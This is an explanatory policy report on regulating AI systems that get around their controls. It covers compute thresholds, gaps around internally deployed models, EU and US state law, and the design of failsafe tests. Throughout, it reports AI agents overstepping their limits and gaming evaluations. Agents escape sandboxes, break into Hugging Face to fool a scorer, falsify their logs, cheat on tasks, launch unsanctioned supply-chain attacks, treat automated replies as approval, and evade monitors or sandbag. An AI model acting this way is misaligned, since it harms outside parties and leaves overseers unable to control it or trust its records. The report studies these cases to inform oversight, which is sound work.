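# Regulating AI systems that can get around their controls: safety tests, audits, release approval and international standards

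## How AI systems get around controls, and where regulation can act

Developers of advanced artificial intelligence limit what their systems can do by running them on isolated machines, withholding internet access, monitoring their activity and keeping a way to switch them off. Some models have nonetheless acted outside these limits, first in tests and then, in 2026, in other companies' live computer systems. Governments have adopted or are considering several responses: tests of the limits themselves, compulsory safety plans, independent audits, official approval before release, shutdown orders, liability for damage, technical standards and international agreements. Each applies at a particular stage of a model's development or use, and which would help depends a good deal on what went wrong.

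### Terms

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Laws often identify these models by the amount of computing power used to train them. An *AI agent* is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks with little human direction, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026) draws the usual contrast with a chatbot, which responds to a person's questions or instructions. The same model can work as either an agent or a chatbot.

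A *control* is any measure that limits what a model can do, such as isolation, restricted access, monitoring or shutdown. A *failsafe* is a control that stops or contains a system after the other controls have failed. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) uses "control" more narrowly, for measures that work before or during a system's operation and prevent failures. It uses *oversight* for detecting failures, repairing them afterwards or changing the incentives for next time. Oversight can prevent harm only where someone also has a control to use, because an alarm doesn't stop a system unless a person or a program acts on it.

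*Circumvention* means that a model acts outside a control that should have bound it, whether or not anyone intended this. *Loss of control* is more serious. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a United Nations expert body, defines it as a situation in which people can no longer reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. Circumvention alone is not loss of control, because a model may get past one control while its operators still have several others.

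A model can exceed its limits because of what its user, its developer or the model itself does. A user can defeat the control. Manheim and Homewood describe a person who changes the standing instructions that keep a model's answers within bounds, or who retrains the model until its safety training no longer works, and they distinguish this from a system that never had a control. A developer can build the control badly or leave it switched off. The model itself can also get past a control during a task, without anyone having asked it to test that control. A law can forbid users to tamper with controls and set a standard of care for developers. A model's own conduct fits less easily into legal categories, because the developer trained the model and chose where to run it but did not order the act and may not have foreseen it. The best-documented case so far involves both circumvention by the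 model and weak controls around it.

### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 cybersecurity tasks. Each task requires a model to break into a piece of software and retrieve hidden data as proof. Developers run such tests to learn what a model can do and what safeguards it will need, so OpenAI tested these models without many of the safeguards on its public products. The models ran as agents in *sandboxes* (isolated virtual computers), with no permission to use the open internet or communicate with one another.

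According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), AI agents left their isolated environment, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also entered part of OpenAI's infrastructure, where they could read 956 stored secrets. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and a smaller part came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which was released to the public.

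The fullest count comes from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI models, worked on it with a researcher from Redwood Research, a safety research group. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files over an unauthorised channel by 13 July, and that about 700 of these agents took part in the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so the participants were a small minority.

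As far as the records show, the agents were trying to pass the test. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which may have no solution. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the channel, 93% came from this group. METR concluded that the agents had already worked out how to produce the required answers, and that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could deceive it. The break-in gained them nothing, because OpenAI's version of the scorer did not make the check they were trying to beat.

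Most of the dates in the table come from the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August. The entry for the 17 July approach to Hugging Face comes from Forlini (2026), *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

| Date, 2026 | Event or warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal OpenAI team observes an agent using the channel, and agents reaching the internet without permission | In early July the leaders of incident response still do not grasp what the channel means |
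| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, which staff trace to an ExploitGym run | On-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Agent activity knocks out an internal service; staff find that an intruder has had administrator-level access | OpenAI takes the service offline and repairs it; testing resumes on 7 July |
| 8–13 July | Agents set up a new channel, reach the internet and break into Hugging Face | OpenAI does not notice |
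| 16–17 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the breach affected OpenAI's data |
| 19–21 July | A security alert at OpenAI leads staff to the agents | OpenAI starts to stop the runs, informs Hugging Face on 20 July and goes public on 21 July |

According to IAPS's *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion before OpenAI had found evidence of the escape. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported at the time that Hugging Face could tell an autonomous agent system was responsible but did not know which model powered it. For several days, then, Hugging Face could not identify its attacker, and OpenAI, which was running the model, was unaware of the attack.

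Some of the alarms worked. Staff saw the forbidden activity in May, and in June they traced an alert to the right evaluation and had the power to end it, but let it run. OpenAI also has programs that read a model's written reasoning and flag dangerous plans, but it did not run them on these evaluations. The company estimates that the monitoring it uses now, after studying the incident, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, questions how much such monitoring protects in practice, because spotting trouble in one agent's record is much easier than raising a useful alert across millions of them.

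Sabin notes that, in the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta also said their models had hacked real systems during testing before release.

### Model failure or corporate failure

On 21 September the UN panel published its first thematic brief, on this incident. Its co-chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, said that researchers had long warned of three conditions that together could lead to loss of control, and that all three had now occurred together in a real system. The conditions are a misaligned goal (one that conflicts with what people intended), the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. In OpenAI's case the goal was to fool the scorer, the capability was skill at finding unknown software flaws, and the environment was a sandbox with ways out and too few people or programs watching it.

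The immediate lesson the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI drew was that OpenAI had neglected basic cybersecurity and that safeguards were advancing more slowly than capabilities. The panel is more worried that current training methods can produce agents that adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. If so, stronger security may not be enough, because an agent that understands a safeguard that holds today could plan around it. The panel's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control, and it offers options from fields such as aviation and nuclear power without recommending any of them.

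Two weeks later, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) rejected the panel's diagnosis in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*. They argue that the system worked just as its design implied, because agents that must hit a set target will predictably turn to harmful shortcuts when every permitted way to it is closed and nobody enforces the rules. In their view, writing that "agent activity" caused a service to fail moves the blame from the company to its product. They also object to reading the agents' messages as the notes of a scheming mind, since such text reflects only what is plausible given the training data and the context. The panel had stated that words like "goal" and "cheat" were shorthand for observable behaviour, and that this behaviour followed from corporate choices, but Tucker and colleagues reply that the rest of the brief does not keep to this.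 Salvaggio (2026) had made a similar complaint in July in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, arguing that the definition of AI in the panel's preliminary report left out the people who design and train it.

The corporate explanation for why the break-in happened in July is hard to fault. OpenAI set tasks that may have been impossible, left off safeguards it already had and resumed testing after a compromise it only partly understood. Its training also encouraged the tendency to cheat. OpenAI found that one training run had rewarded agents for probing off-limits parts of their environment, and that this behaviour became more common as the run went on.

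But the models' conduct still needs explaining. When agents in the same evaluation found the channel, some refused to join the attack, while others noted that it was outside their task and joined anyway. When OpenAI later repeated the evaluation with the instructions and software that surround its public products, the tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. Tucker and colleagues could fairly cite that figure, since it shows how much a precaution already available to OpenAI would have helped. But it also shows that the model had a tendency that the precaution had to suppress, and nobody knows whether the same precaution will work on a more capable successor.

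METR reports that agents had falsified small parts of their own activity records in roughly 7% of the transcripts it assessed. This matters whatever one thinks about machine minds, because courts, auditors and accident investigators all work from records. Even a remedy that deals only with corporate conduct therefore depends on solving the technical problem of how to keep logs that the system under investigation cannot alter.

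The two diagnoses nevertheless lead to different laws. If the main problem is what training produces, even a careful company can end up with a dangerous model, so regulation has to examine the model itself. That favours testing how often the model breaks rules when it has the chance, giving outside investigators access, and requiring evidence that safeguards would hold against a system that understands them. It may also favour halting training until that evidence exists. If the main problem is corporate conduct, more familiar law can address much of it, through duties to secure test environments and act on warnings, and through liability to third parties. Tucker and colleagues prefer liability partly because a legislature can impose it without first settling the dispute over catastrophic risk.

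The panel had also considered liability, and saw difficulties in proving causation, deciding what counts as reasonable care and covering losses too large for one firm. Weil (2026), in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, supports liability but thinks the law needs three changes first. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, thinks the gaps in the law are widest for model developers. Since the incident involved both a model with a dangerous tendency and a company that ignored warnings about it, a government has little reason to choose only one family of remedies, and the dispute is more about which to put first.

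### Where rules can act

Regulators can act earliest while a developer is training a model and using it internally. MacCarthy and Beier (2026), in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, stress that the summer's harm arose entirely at this stage, before any outsider had access to the models, and they want policymakers to oversee the writing of scientific protocols for AI experiments. Existing law often applies only from a later stage. Küsters judges that the incident probably falls outside the reporting duties of the European Union's AI Act, because the Act exempts testing before a product reaches the market.

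Release is the more traditional point of control, where regulators check medicines and aircraft. Tests at release can show how easily users could defeat a model's safeguards. For an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, this is the last chance to check, because the developer cannot recall the copies. A release check would have done little about the break-in at Hugging Face. It could have covered GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model that drove the attack was never going to be released.

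After a failure, rules can also require a developer to stop the system, warn those affected, inform the authorities and pay for the damage. OpenAI has since adopted a rule of this kind, though it can relax this rule at any time. Staff should pause the activity after any alert of the most severe class unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is false. Such a rule might have ended the run two weeks before the break-in if someone had classed the 27 June alert as severe. It is even less settled who should pay when a test harms an outsider. American state prosecutors have begun to investigate OpenAI. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes how the incidents have revived a European debate over liability, which the European Commission left unresolved when it withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive.

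## Which models are covered, and from what moment

Every law on frontier models sets a *threshold* and a *trigger*. The threshold determines which models or companies the law covers. The trigger is the event that starts a duty, such as the beginning of training, use inside the company or release. A duty applies only when a developer has met both, so a duty that begins at release would not have applied to OpenAI's unreleased research model, however large it was.

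### Compute, revenue and capability

Legislators have mostly used *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, to decide which models are covered. Engineers calculate the compute for pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, by multiplying six by the number of parameters (adjustable values) the model uses for each token and by the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. A model that uses a trillion parameters for each token and trains on 13 trillion tokens needs about 8×10²⁵ operations.

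The European Union's AI Act has the lowest compute threshold. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose *systemic risk* if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, and its provider must then meet the Act's strictest obligations for such models. The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold as posing systemic risk because of its capabilities or reach.

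California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶, ten times higher. The statutory definition, which the California Department of Technology reproduces, counts the original training run plus later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes. Most of the law's duties fall only on a *large* frontier developer, one that together with its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. New York's RAISE Act, as amended, uses the same compute and revenue thresholds. Illinois has also passed a law, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups with the other two because all three deal with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

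The revenue test spares small companies the paperwork. In California, the bill's sponsors raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to answer opponents, according to a committee analysis from the California Assembly (2025). They also dropped models below the compute threshold and removed the Attorney General's power to adjust who counts as a covered developer. In its findings, printed in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the legislature accepts that smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risk and need a further law. The revenue test can also miss a laboratory that has wealthy investors but no product yet.

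A compute threshold is practical because a developer can calculate the figure before training starts. SB 53 requires the Department of Technology to review the definitions every year, with the first report due by 1 January 2027. The department must consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law will cover them, how simple the calculation is and whether outsiders can check it. A capability threshold makes it hard for developers to tell in advance, because they can't test a model before training it.

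### What a compute figure misses

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published figures on the computation used to train Claude models in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that set new performance records, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports. This undermines the 10²⁶ threshold, which looked reasonable while the best models were also the largest. Anthropic's figure includes the training that follows pretraining, according to a forum post, backslashN's Shortform (2026), and California counts this later training too. By Anthropic's own numbers, then, most of its 2026 models are not frontier models under SB 53.

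Anthropic may well remain a frontier developer, since one model above the 10²⁶ threshold is enough, and its biggest models may exceed it, according to a reply to the same post. But California's transparency report is due when a developer deploys a new or substantially modified *frontier model*, according to the National Law Review. The law therefore requires no such report for a Claude model below the threshold, however capable the model is.

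Kaplan also says that public estimates of Claude's training compute have typically been too high. Outsiders therefore depend heavily on the developer's own count to tell whether a model crosses the threshold.

Four days before Kaplan's article, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected to a proposed threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that he argued it would burden smaller developers and that leading models are near 10²⁷. Kaplan's figures contradict the second point for most of one leading company's models. The first point still holds, because a 10²⁵ threshold will soon cover many models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts between 103 and 306 models above it by the end of 2028. Epoch AI, a research group, concludes that regulators must either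 cope with large numbers of models or raise the threshold over time.

Better algorithms, however, are a reason to lower the threshold. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁵ about 15 months later. A government that raises the threshold to keep its list short will therefore exempt models as capable as those it first meant to cover.

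*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) had already advised regulators to update such thresholds and combine them with other measures. A good second measure is hard to find. Single benchmarks go out of date within months or years, so Ho and colleagues put models and benchmarks on one statistical scale, which makes it possible to compare models that were never tested on the same benchmarks. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on *pretraining loss*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Developers can measure it before later training begins.

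Kaplan objects to loss as a measure because much of a model's ability now comes from that later training. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its o3 model but scored 137 to o3's 149. The comparisons are rough, since the companies measure loss on different data and the index scores come from different test settings, but they're enough to rule out using loss alone as a legal threshold. Kaplan also warns that a limit on pretraining alone would encourage developers to do more reinforcement learning, which carries its own alignment risks.

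### Staying under the line

A developer can also deliberately and legally stay outside these laws, though California has blocked two obvious ways of doing so. Splitting one training run into several stages doesn't help because later stages count towards the total, and moving sales into a subsidiary doesn't help because affiliates' revenue counts too.

Companies seem to have other ways to avoid the thresholds. A company can train a very large model, keep it in-house and use its answers to teach a smaller one, a method called distillation. California's definition includes compute from the original training run and later changes to a model, but it doesn't mention compute used to train a separate teacher. The company could then release the small model without a transparency report, and the large one wouldn't need a report because it is never released. A company can also use more computing power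 when it runs a model instead of when it trains it, which a threshold based only on training compute doesn't count. Europe's code of practice for general-purpose models, which developers sign voluntarily to show that they comply with the Act, treats a rise in this running compute as a reason to update a model's safety report.

Coverage also depends on location. New York's law covers only models that developers build, deploy or operate at least partly in the state, and the EU Act's definition of putting a system into service for a company's own use refers to use in the Union. No evidence suggests that Anthropic kept its models small for legal reasons. Kaplan credits faster algorithms, so a developer can drop out of coverage without intending to.

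### The internal deployment gap

Besides setting a threshold, lawmakers must decide when duties begin. Six months before the Hugging Face incident, Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, examined how the EU, California, New York and a bill in the US Congress treat models that a company uses only internally. Such models often run with fewer safeguards and wider access than the public versions. Staff may let them change code, start training runs or direct other AI systems, and no customer or outside researcher is there to notice when something goes wrong.

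The congressional bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, defines "developer" broadly enough to include a company that builds a model for its own research, and officials could demand that company's code, training data and model weights. But the bill defines "deploy" as giving access to someone outside the developer's custody, so its ban on deploying without compliance does not cover a model that the developer keeps in-house.

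The state laws deal with internal use better. In both California and New York, a large developer's safety framework must cover its catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. The developer must also review its assessments before it uses a frontier model "extensively internally", and send regulators a confidential summary every quarter. Neither statute defines "extensively", so a lawyer could argue either way about whether OpenAI's July evaluation qualifies. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, but it was testing the models and not relying on them for work.

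A model may have no clear moment of deployment. Kwon and Casper imagine a company that assesses a model in January, then retrains it daily through February while giving it new tools. By March the model may be considerably more capable, but the company could call each change too small to report. The European code calls for another review when capabilities change materially, but the developer also judges whether that has happened.

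Regulators can also demand information only from companies they know are covered, but to know that, they need information about the companies' training compute and internal use. New York partly solves this by making large developers register before they develop or operate a frontier model in the state, while California has no register.

### Does the EU Act reach unreleased models?

The narrower reading of the Act starts with Article 2, which covers companies that place general-purpose *models* on the market but uses "putting into service" only for AI *systems*. On this reading, a model that no outsider can obtain is out of scope. Article 2(8) also excludes research, testing and development before a product reaches the market or enters service. Küsters's judgement that the July incident probably fell outside the Act's reporting duties fits this reading.

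The broader reading relies on the system that a company builds around its model. Article 3(11) defines putting into service to include supply "for own use". Recital 97, in the Act's explanatory preamble, adds that a model counts as placed on the market when its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Employees rarely use a model on its own, without tools or access to company infrastructure, so Kwon and Casper think the Act covers most internal models in operational use. Article 2(6) exempts systems built solely for scientific research, but they think speeding up commercial AI development should not qualify. After the incident, Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, likewise argued that companies cannot assume a model is out of scope because it stays in-house.

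Both sides can cite the same recital. It exempts models used for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights, but it also says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. A recital helps courts interpret a law but cannot create a duty by itself, and these boundaries were still untested when Kwon and Casper wrote.

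The broader reading is persuasive for a coding agent that staff use every day, but weaker for a model that a company is only testing, as OpenAI was in July. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future incidents may not be. OpenAI did inform the EU's AI Office, but that doesn't show it was required to. The case is also a poor precedent for purely internal models, because it involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released.

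Which models are covered, and from when, has mattered more since 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Restricting market access has little effect on a model that was never for sale, so the fine is the main penalty in these cases.

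### A worked example

Suppose a company with $2 billion in revenue trains a model using 8×10²⁵ operations, including all later training. Its engineers use the model to write code and run experiments at offices in California, New York, Chicago and Dublin. Nobody outside the company has access. For the table, suppose also that all four laws are in force.

| Law | Is the model above the compute line? | Duties during internal use | What would start or extend them |
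|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, eight times over | Broader reading: systemic-risk duties. Narrower reading: none | Broader reading: use in Dublin. Narrower reading: release in the EU |
| California, SB 53 | No | None for this model | Further training that takes the total above 10²⁶ |
| New York, RAISE Act | No | None for this model | The same |
| Illinois | No, if the state also uses 10²⁶ | None, on the same condition | The same |

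Under the broader reading of the European rules, the company must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing 10²⁵ floating-point operations of training compute, or of learning that it will. It also needs a safety framework and must report serious incidents. The code of practice requires the fullest safety reports only when a developer places a model on the market, so even under this reading regulators might see the company's general policy but little about this particular model. If the company kept the model out of Dublin, it would be much harder to argue that European duties apply.

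The company has no duties for this model in California or New York, and releasing it would not create any. If the company also owned a second, larger model, it would be a large frontier developer, but the duties would apply to the larger model.

Now suppose the engineers add 3×10²⁵ operations of reinforcement learning. The total reaches 1.1×10²⁶ and both state laws apply. The company must address internal risks in its framework, review its assessments before extensive internal use, and begin the quarterly summaries. New York also requires it to register. If the company had planned the extra training from the start, California would have treated it as a frontier developer from the first day of training, because the definition includes anyone who has begun training and "intends to use" enough compute. The company would still not have to publish the transparency report until it released the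 model.

An 8×10²⁵ model is a realistic test case for the state laws because, on Kaplan's figures, some of the most capable models of 2026 may have been about this size or smaller.

### Triggers that do not wait for release

Kwon and Casper describe several remedies and their drawbacks without choosing one. The most direct is to base duties on what a system does, whatever the company calls it. Obligations could begin when the company relies on a model for consequential work, when the model has access to sensitive infrastructure, or when it runs with reduced safeguards. If these triggers replaced the compute threshold, the coding model in the example would be covered immediately. OpenAI's July evaluation would also be covered, because it ran with reduced safeguards. But many other tests of dangerous capabilities also run with reduced safeguards, and a law that burdened each one might lead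 companies to run fewer of them.

A mechanical trigger would be easier to check. The law could have duties begin once a company uses a set amount of computing power to *run* a model, and tens of thousands of agents would quickly reach a modest limit. As with training compute, a large amount of harmless work would count for more than a short, dangerous experiment. Test results showing, for example, skilled deception could also trigger duties, as could a pattern of incidents, although companies might then train their models to pass the tests.

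Anthropic's proposal, a response to Pachocki, would combine a finished model's capabilities, its ability to escape monitoring, and the share of AI development done by AI. The last measures internal use, so it would reflect the use of a model that never reaches a customer.

In November 2026, a California state report recommended baseline standards for all AI companies and independent safety testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). If the legislature agreed, the state's rules could cover more companies and begin well before a model is released. Officials would still have to learn that an internal model exists, and even New York's register lists developers but not the models they run.

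## Testing failsafes before a model is used or released

OpenAI had several controls that could have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, but the sandbox had a way out, the monitoring programs were not running, and staff had let a run continue after the alert of 27 June. Failsafe tests are meant to find faults like these before anyone relies on the controls. A legislature that wants to require such tests must decide what the developer has to test, what counts as a pass and what happens after a failure.

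### From a named control to a decision

Testers first state the control as a claim that a test could prove false. For example, they can test "no agent in this run can reach a machine outside the research network", while "the model runs in a sandbox" is too vague. The *Incident Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, describes an accident in which agents in 10 of 122 test runs in July 2026 took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. No agent broke out of its sandbox. The institute had left internet access on so that agents could download tools, and it had not told them to leave outsiders alone. Testers who checked only for a breakout would have found nothing wrong, because the missing control was a limit on what agents did with their internet access.

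Testers next need to define which failures matter. OpenAI named two for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026: a malicious user directs the model to attack someone, or the model takes unauthorised action itself. A filter on users' requests may prevent the first but do nothing about the second. Testers also need to separate trivial failures from serious ones, or a model that opens a forbidden file will count the same as one that breaks into a company's systems.

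After choosing a test that can detect the failure, testers should set the pass mark before running it, since anyone who has seen the results can find a reason to excuse the failures. The pass mark should include a maximum failure rate, a confidence level, and a list of failures so serious that a single one is enough to fail the test.

Testers record which safeguards were on during the run, because they are measuring the model itself when the filters are off and something closer to the product when they are on. The test also needs its own containment. The AI Security Institute noticed its accident through general security monitoring that was not designed to watch the evaluation, and it shut down every run within an hour of the alert. It is now adding live monitoring and tighter network limits. It will also check that agents can solve each task by the intended route, because in some of the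 July runs a faulty prompt had led the agent to conclude that no legitimate solution existed.

The last step is a decision to proceed, restrict the model's use, repair the control or stop. After a repair, testing starts again because the earlier results came from the unrepaired system.

Six kinds of test cover most of what a regulator would want to know:

| Test | Question | What a good result leaves open |
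|---|---|---|
| Capability | Can the model do something dangerous? | Whether it could with better tools or more attempts |
| Propensity | How often does it do something forbidden when it has the chance? | Its conduct in situations the testers did not build |
| Containment | Can it get out of its environment? | Holes that nobody has found yet |
| Monitoring | Do the monitors detect a violation, and how soon? | Unfamiliar violations, and whether anyone acts on the alert |
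| Shutdown | Does the model stop on command, and does its work stop too? | Its response when stopping would cost it the task |
| Emergency-stop drill | How long does it take to get from the violation to the model's last output? | Emergencies unlike the one in the drill |

### Capability and propensity

A capability test is meant to measure the most a model can do, so testers usually remove the model's safeguards. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) used a simulated company network called Zero Energy, which the institute built without deliberately adding a way in and then reviewed for security. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026). The fastest attempt took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing (Thesis9, *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on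 Its Own?*, 2026). Nobody was defending the network and a setup error gave the model a head start, so the result does not show that the model could get into a well-guarded company. The result is still relevant to containment, because a sandbox is also a network that people have configured. A developer that wants to contain this model in a sandbox should have good reason to think the sandbox is harder to break than Zero Energy.

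Getting around a failsafe in a test proves that a model has the ability, but a failed attempt is much weaker evidence that it doesn't. The testers may have given the model poor tools, or the model may have held back. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra could deliberately underperform without detection when testers pushed it to evade the monitors.

A propensity test measures what a model does when it has a choice. In July the AI Security Institute counted how often models cheated on its cybersecurity tasks. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) describes cheating as taking an out-of-scope or prohibited action to reach the goal. All five models cheated in some runs. The Decoder gives rates from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% (67 of 475 runs) for GPT-5.4. Models often did not admit to cheating when questioned afterwards, so asking a model what it did is a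 poor substitute for reading the logs.

### The GPT-6 Astra simulations

After the accidents of the summer, the AI Security Institute wanted to find out whether the next OpenAI model would attack outsiders during a test, without putting any outsiders at risk. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, published on 28 September 2026, describes a test in which other language models simulated the whole setting, and Astra's actions had no effect outside the simulation. Astra's only instruction was to complete a cybersecurity evaluation. The institute switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers, the filters that block dangerous activity, because they would have stopped the acts it was trying to count.

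The most important failure was a full *supply-chain attack*, in which an attacker slips malicious code into software that other people use. Astra carried one out in 29.2% of runs, against projects unrelated to its task. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs, and GPT-5.5 never did, though it was given a smaller set of tests (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*).

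The institute then took the 10 scenarios most likely to provoke an attack and told the model more plainly that anything not listed was out of scope. Full attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. This is a good argument for requiring developers to state the limits of a task, but it doesn't justify relying on the instruction. If the runs were independent, the true rate of full attacks could still be anywhere from about 2% to 20%.

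Astra often requested permission before it attacked. The only reply was an automatic message telling it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval even after noting that no human had written it. Many companies rely on an approval step for risky actions, but that step works as a control only if someone can refuse the request.

The main limit, as the institute acknowledges, is that Astra may have recognised the simulation and behaved differently because of it (evaluation awareness). The 29.2% figure also comes from scenarios that the institute designed to offer a temptation, with the filters off, so it can't be used to predict how often the public product attacks anyone.

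OpenAI's own propensity test gave the opposite ranking. OpenAI replayed 54,218 tasks that its staff had given to its coding agent, Codex, and looked for serious misconduct. Astra received 34 serious flags and Sol received 73, according to Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. Based on this and other tests, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls Astra better aligned than Sol.

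Both results can be right, because the institute's scenarios gave models a reason to attack a stranger's software and everyday coding rarely does. A model can improve on ordinary work and get worse in the rare situation where a forbidden act would help it finish. OpenAI's figure is more relevant to someone choosing a coding assistant, but the institute's matters more for failsafes, which exist for that rare situation. A law that required developers to pass "a propensity test" without specifying which one would let them choose the one that made their models look better.

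### Containment and monitoring

In a containment test, people or models try to get out of a restricted environment. OpenAI now has groups of its strongest models try to reach the internet or cross the boundaries of its research systems, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). There are three nested barriers: a sandbox that restricts what the model may do, a virtual machine that separates its work from the underlying computer, and a network boundary that cuts the whole cluster off from the internet.

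Staff can fix any weakness that leads to an escape in a test, but a test with no escape shows only that the attackers did not find a weakness in the time they had. OpenAI hardened its research environments and attacked them itself to look for weaknesses during a two-week pause in reinforcement learning that it announced in August. On 20 September, a research model still found a gap in the network filtering.

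Monitoring tests are harder to design, since a monitor can fail by missing a violation, reporting it too late or burying it among false alarms. One method is to replay known incidents. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes rerunning a small set of cases in which a model had misbehaved, this time with new monitoring. The monitors caught considerably more than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. Replays can show that the company has learned from past incidents, but they are weak evidence that its monitors will catch the next one, particularly if a model's misconduct changes as its abilities grow.

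A tougher method is to instruct the model to evade the monitors. When OpenAI did this with Astra, the model could sometimes carry out sabotage undetected. It was also less likely than Sol to write incriminating reasoning where a monitor could read it. Astra may rarely try to evade monitors without instructions, but the result weakens any safety argument that relies on monitoring as the final safeguard.

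Tests should also set a maximum false alarm rate. Suppose serious violations occur in 630 of every million tasks, about the rate of serious flags in OpenAI's replay. A monitor that catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless tasks will produce about 600 true alerts and 10,000 false ones per million tasks. Staff who find nothing wrong in 16 out of 17 alerts will start to dismiss them, so a law that sets only a minimum detection rate could make the system less safe.

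### Shutdown tests and timed drills

A shutdown test checks whether a model obeys a stop command and whether the stop works without the model's cooperation. To check the first, testers give an agent a long task, tell it to stop halfway through, and see whether it complies, delays or interferes with the command. To check the second, they have to look for work that continues after the model has stopped, because halting a model does not end a program it has already started on another machine or cancel a password it has copied.

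An emergency-stop drill also tests how staff respond and how long the stop takes. The incident of 20 September shows why both belong in the test. The research model had used the gap in the filtering to send a question to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*. The alert easily met OpenAI's target. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that the company had set that target in August, at 30 minutes from a concern. But the automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

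OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. It added blocks at two independent layers of the network. It decided not to resume training the model involved and plans to start a new run instead.

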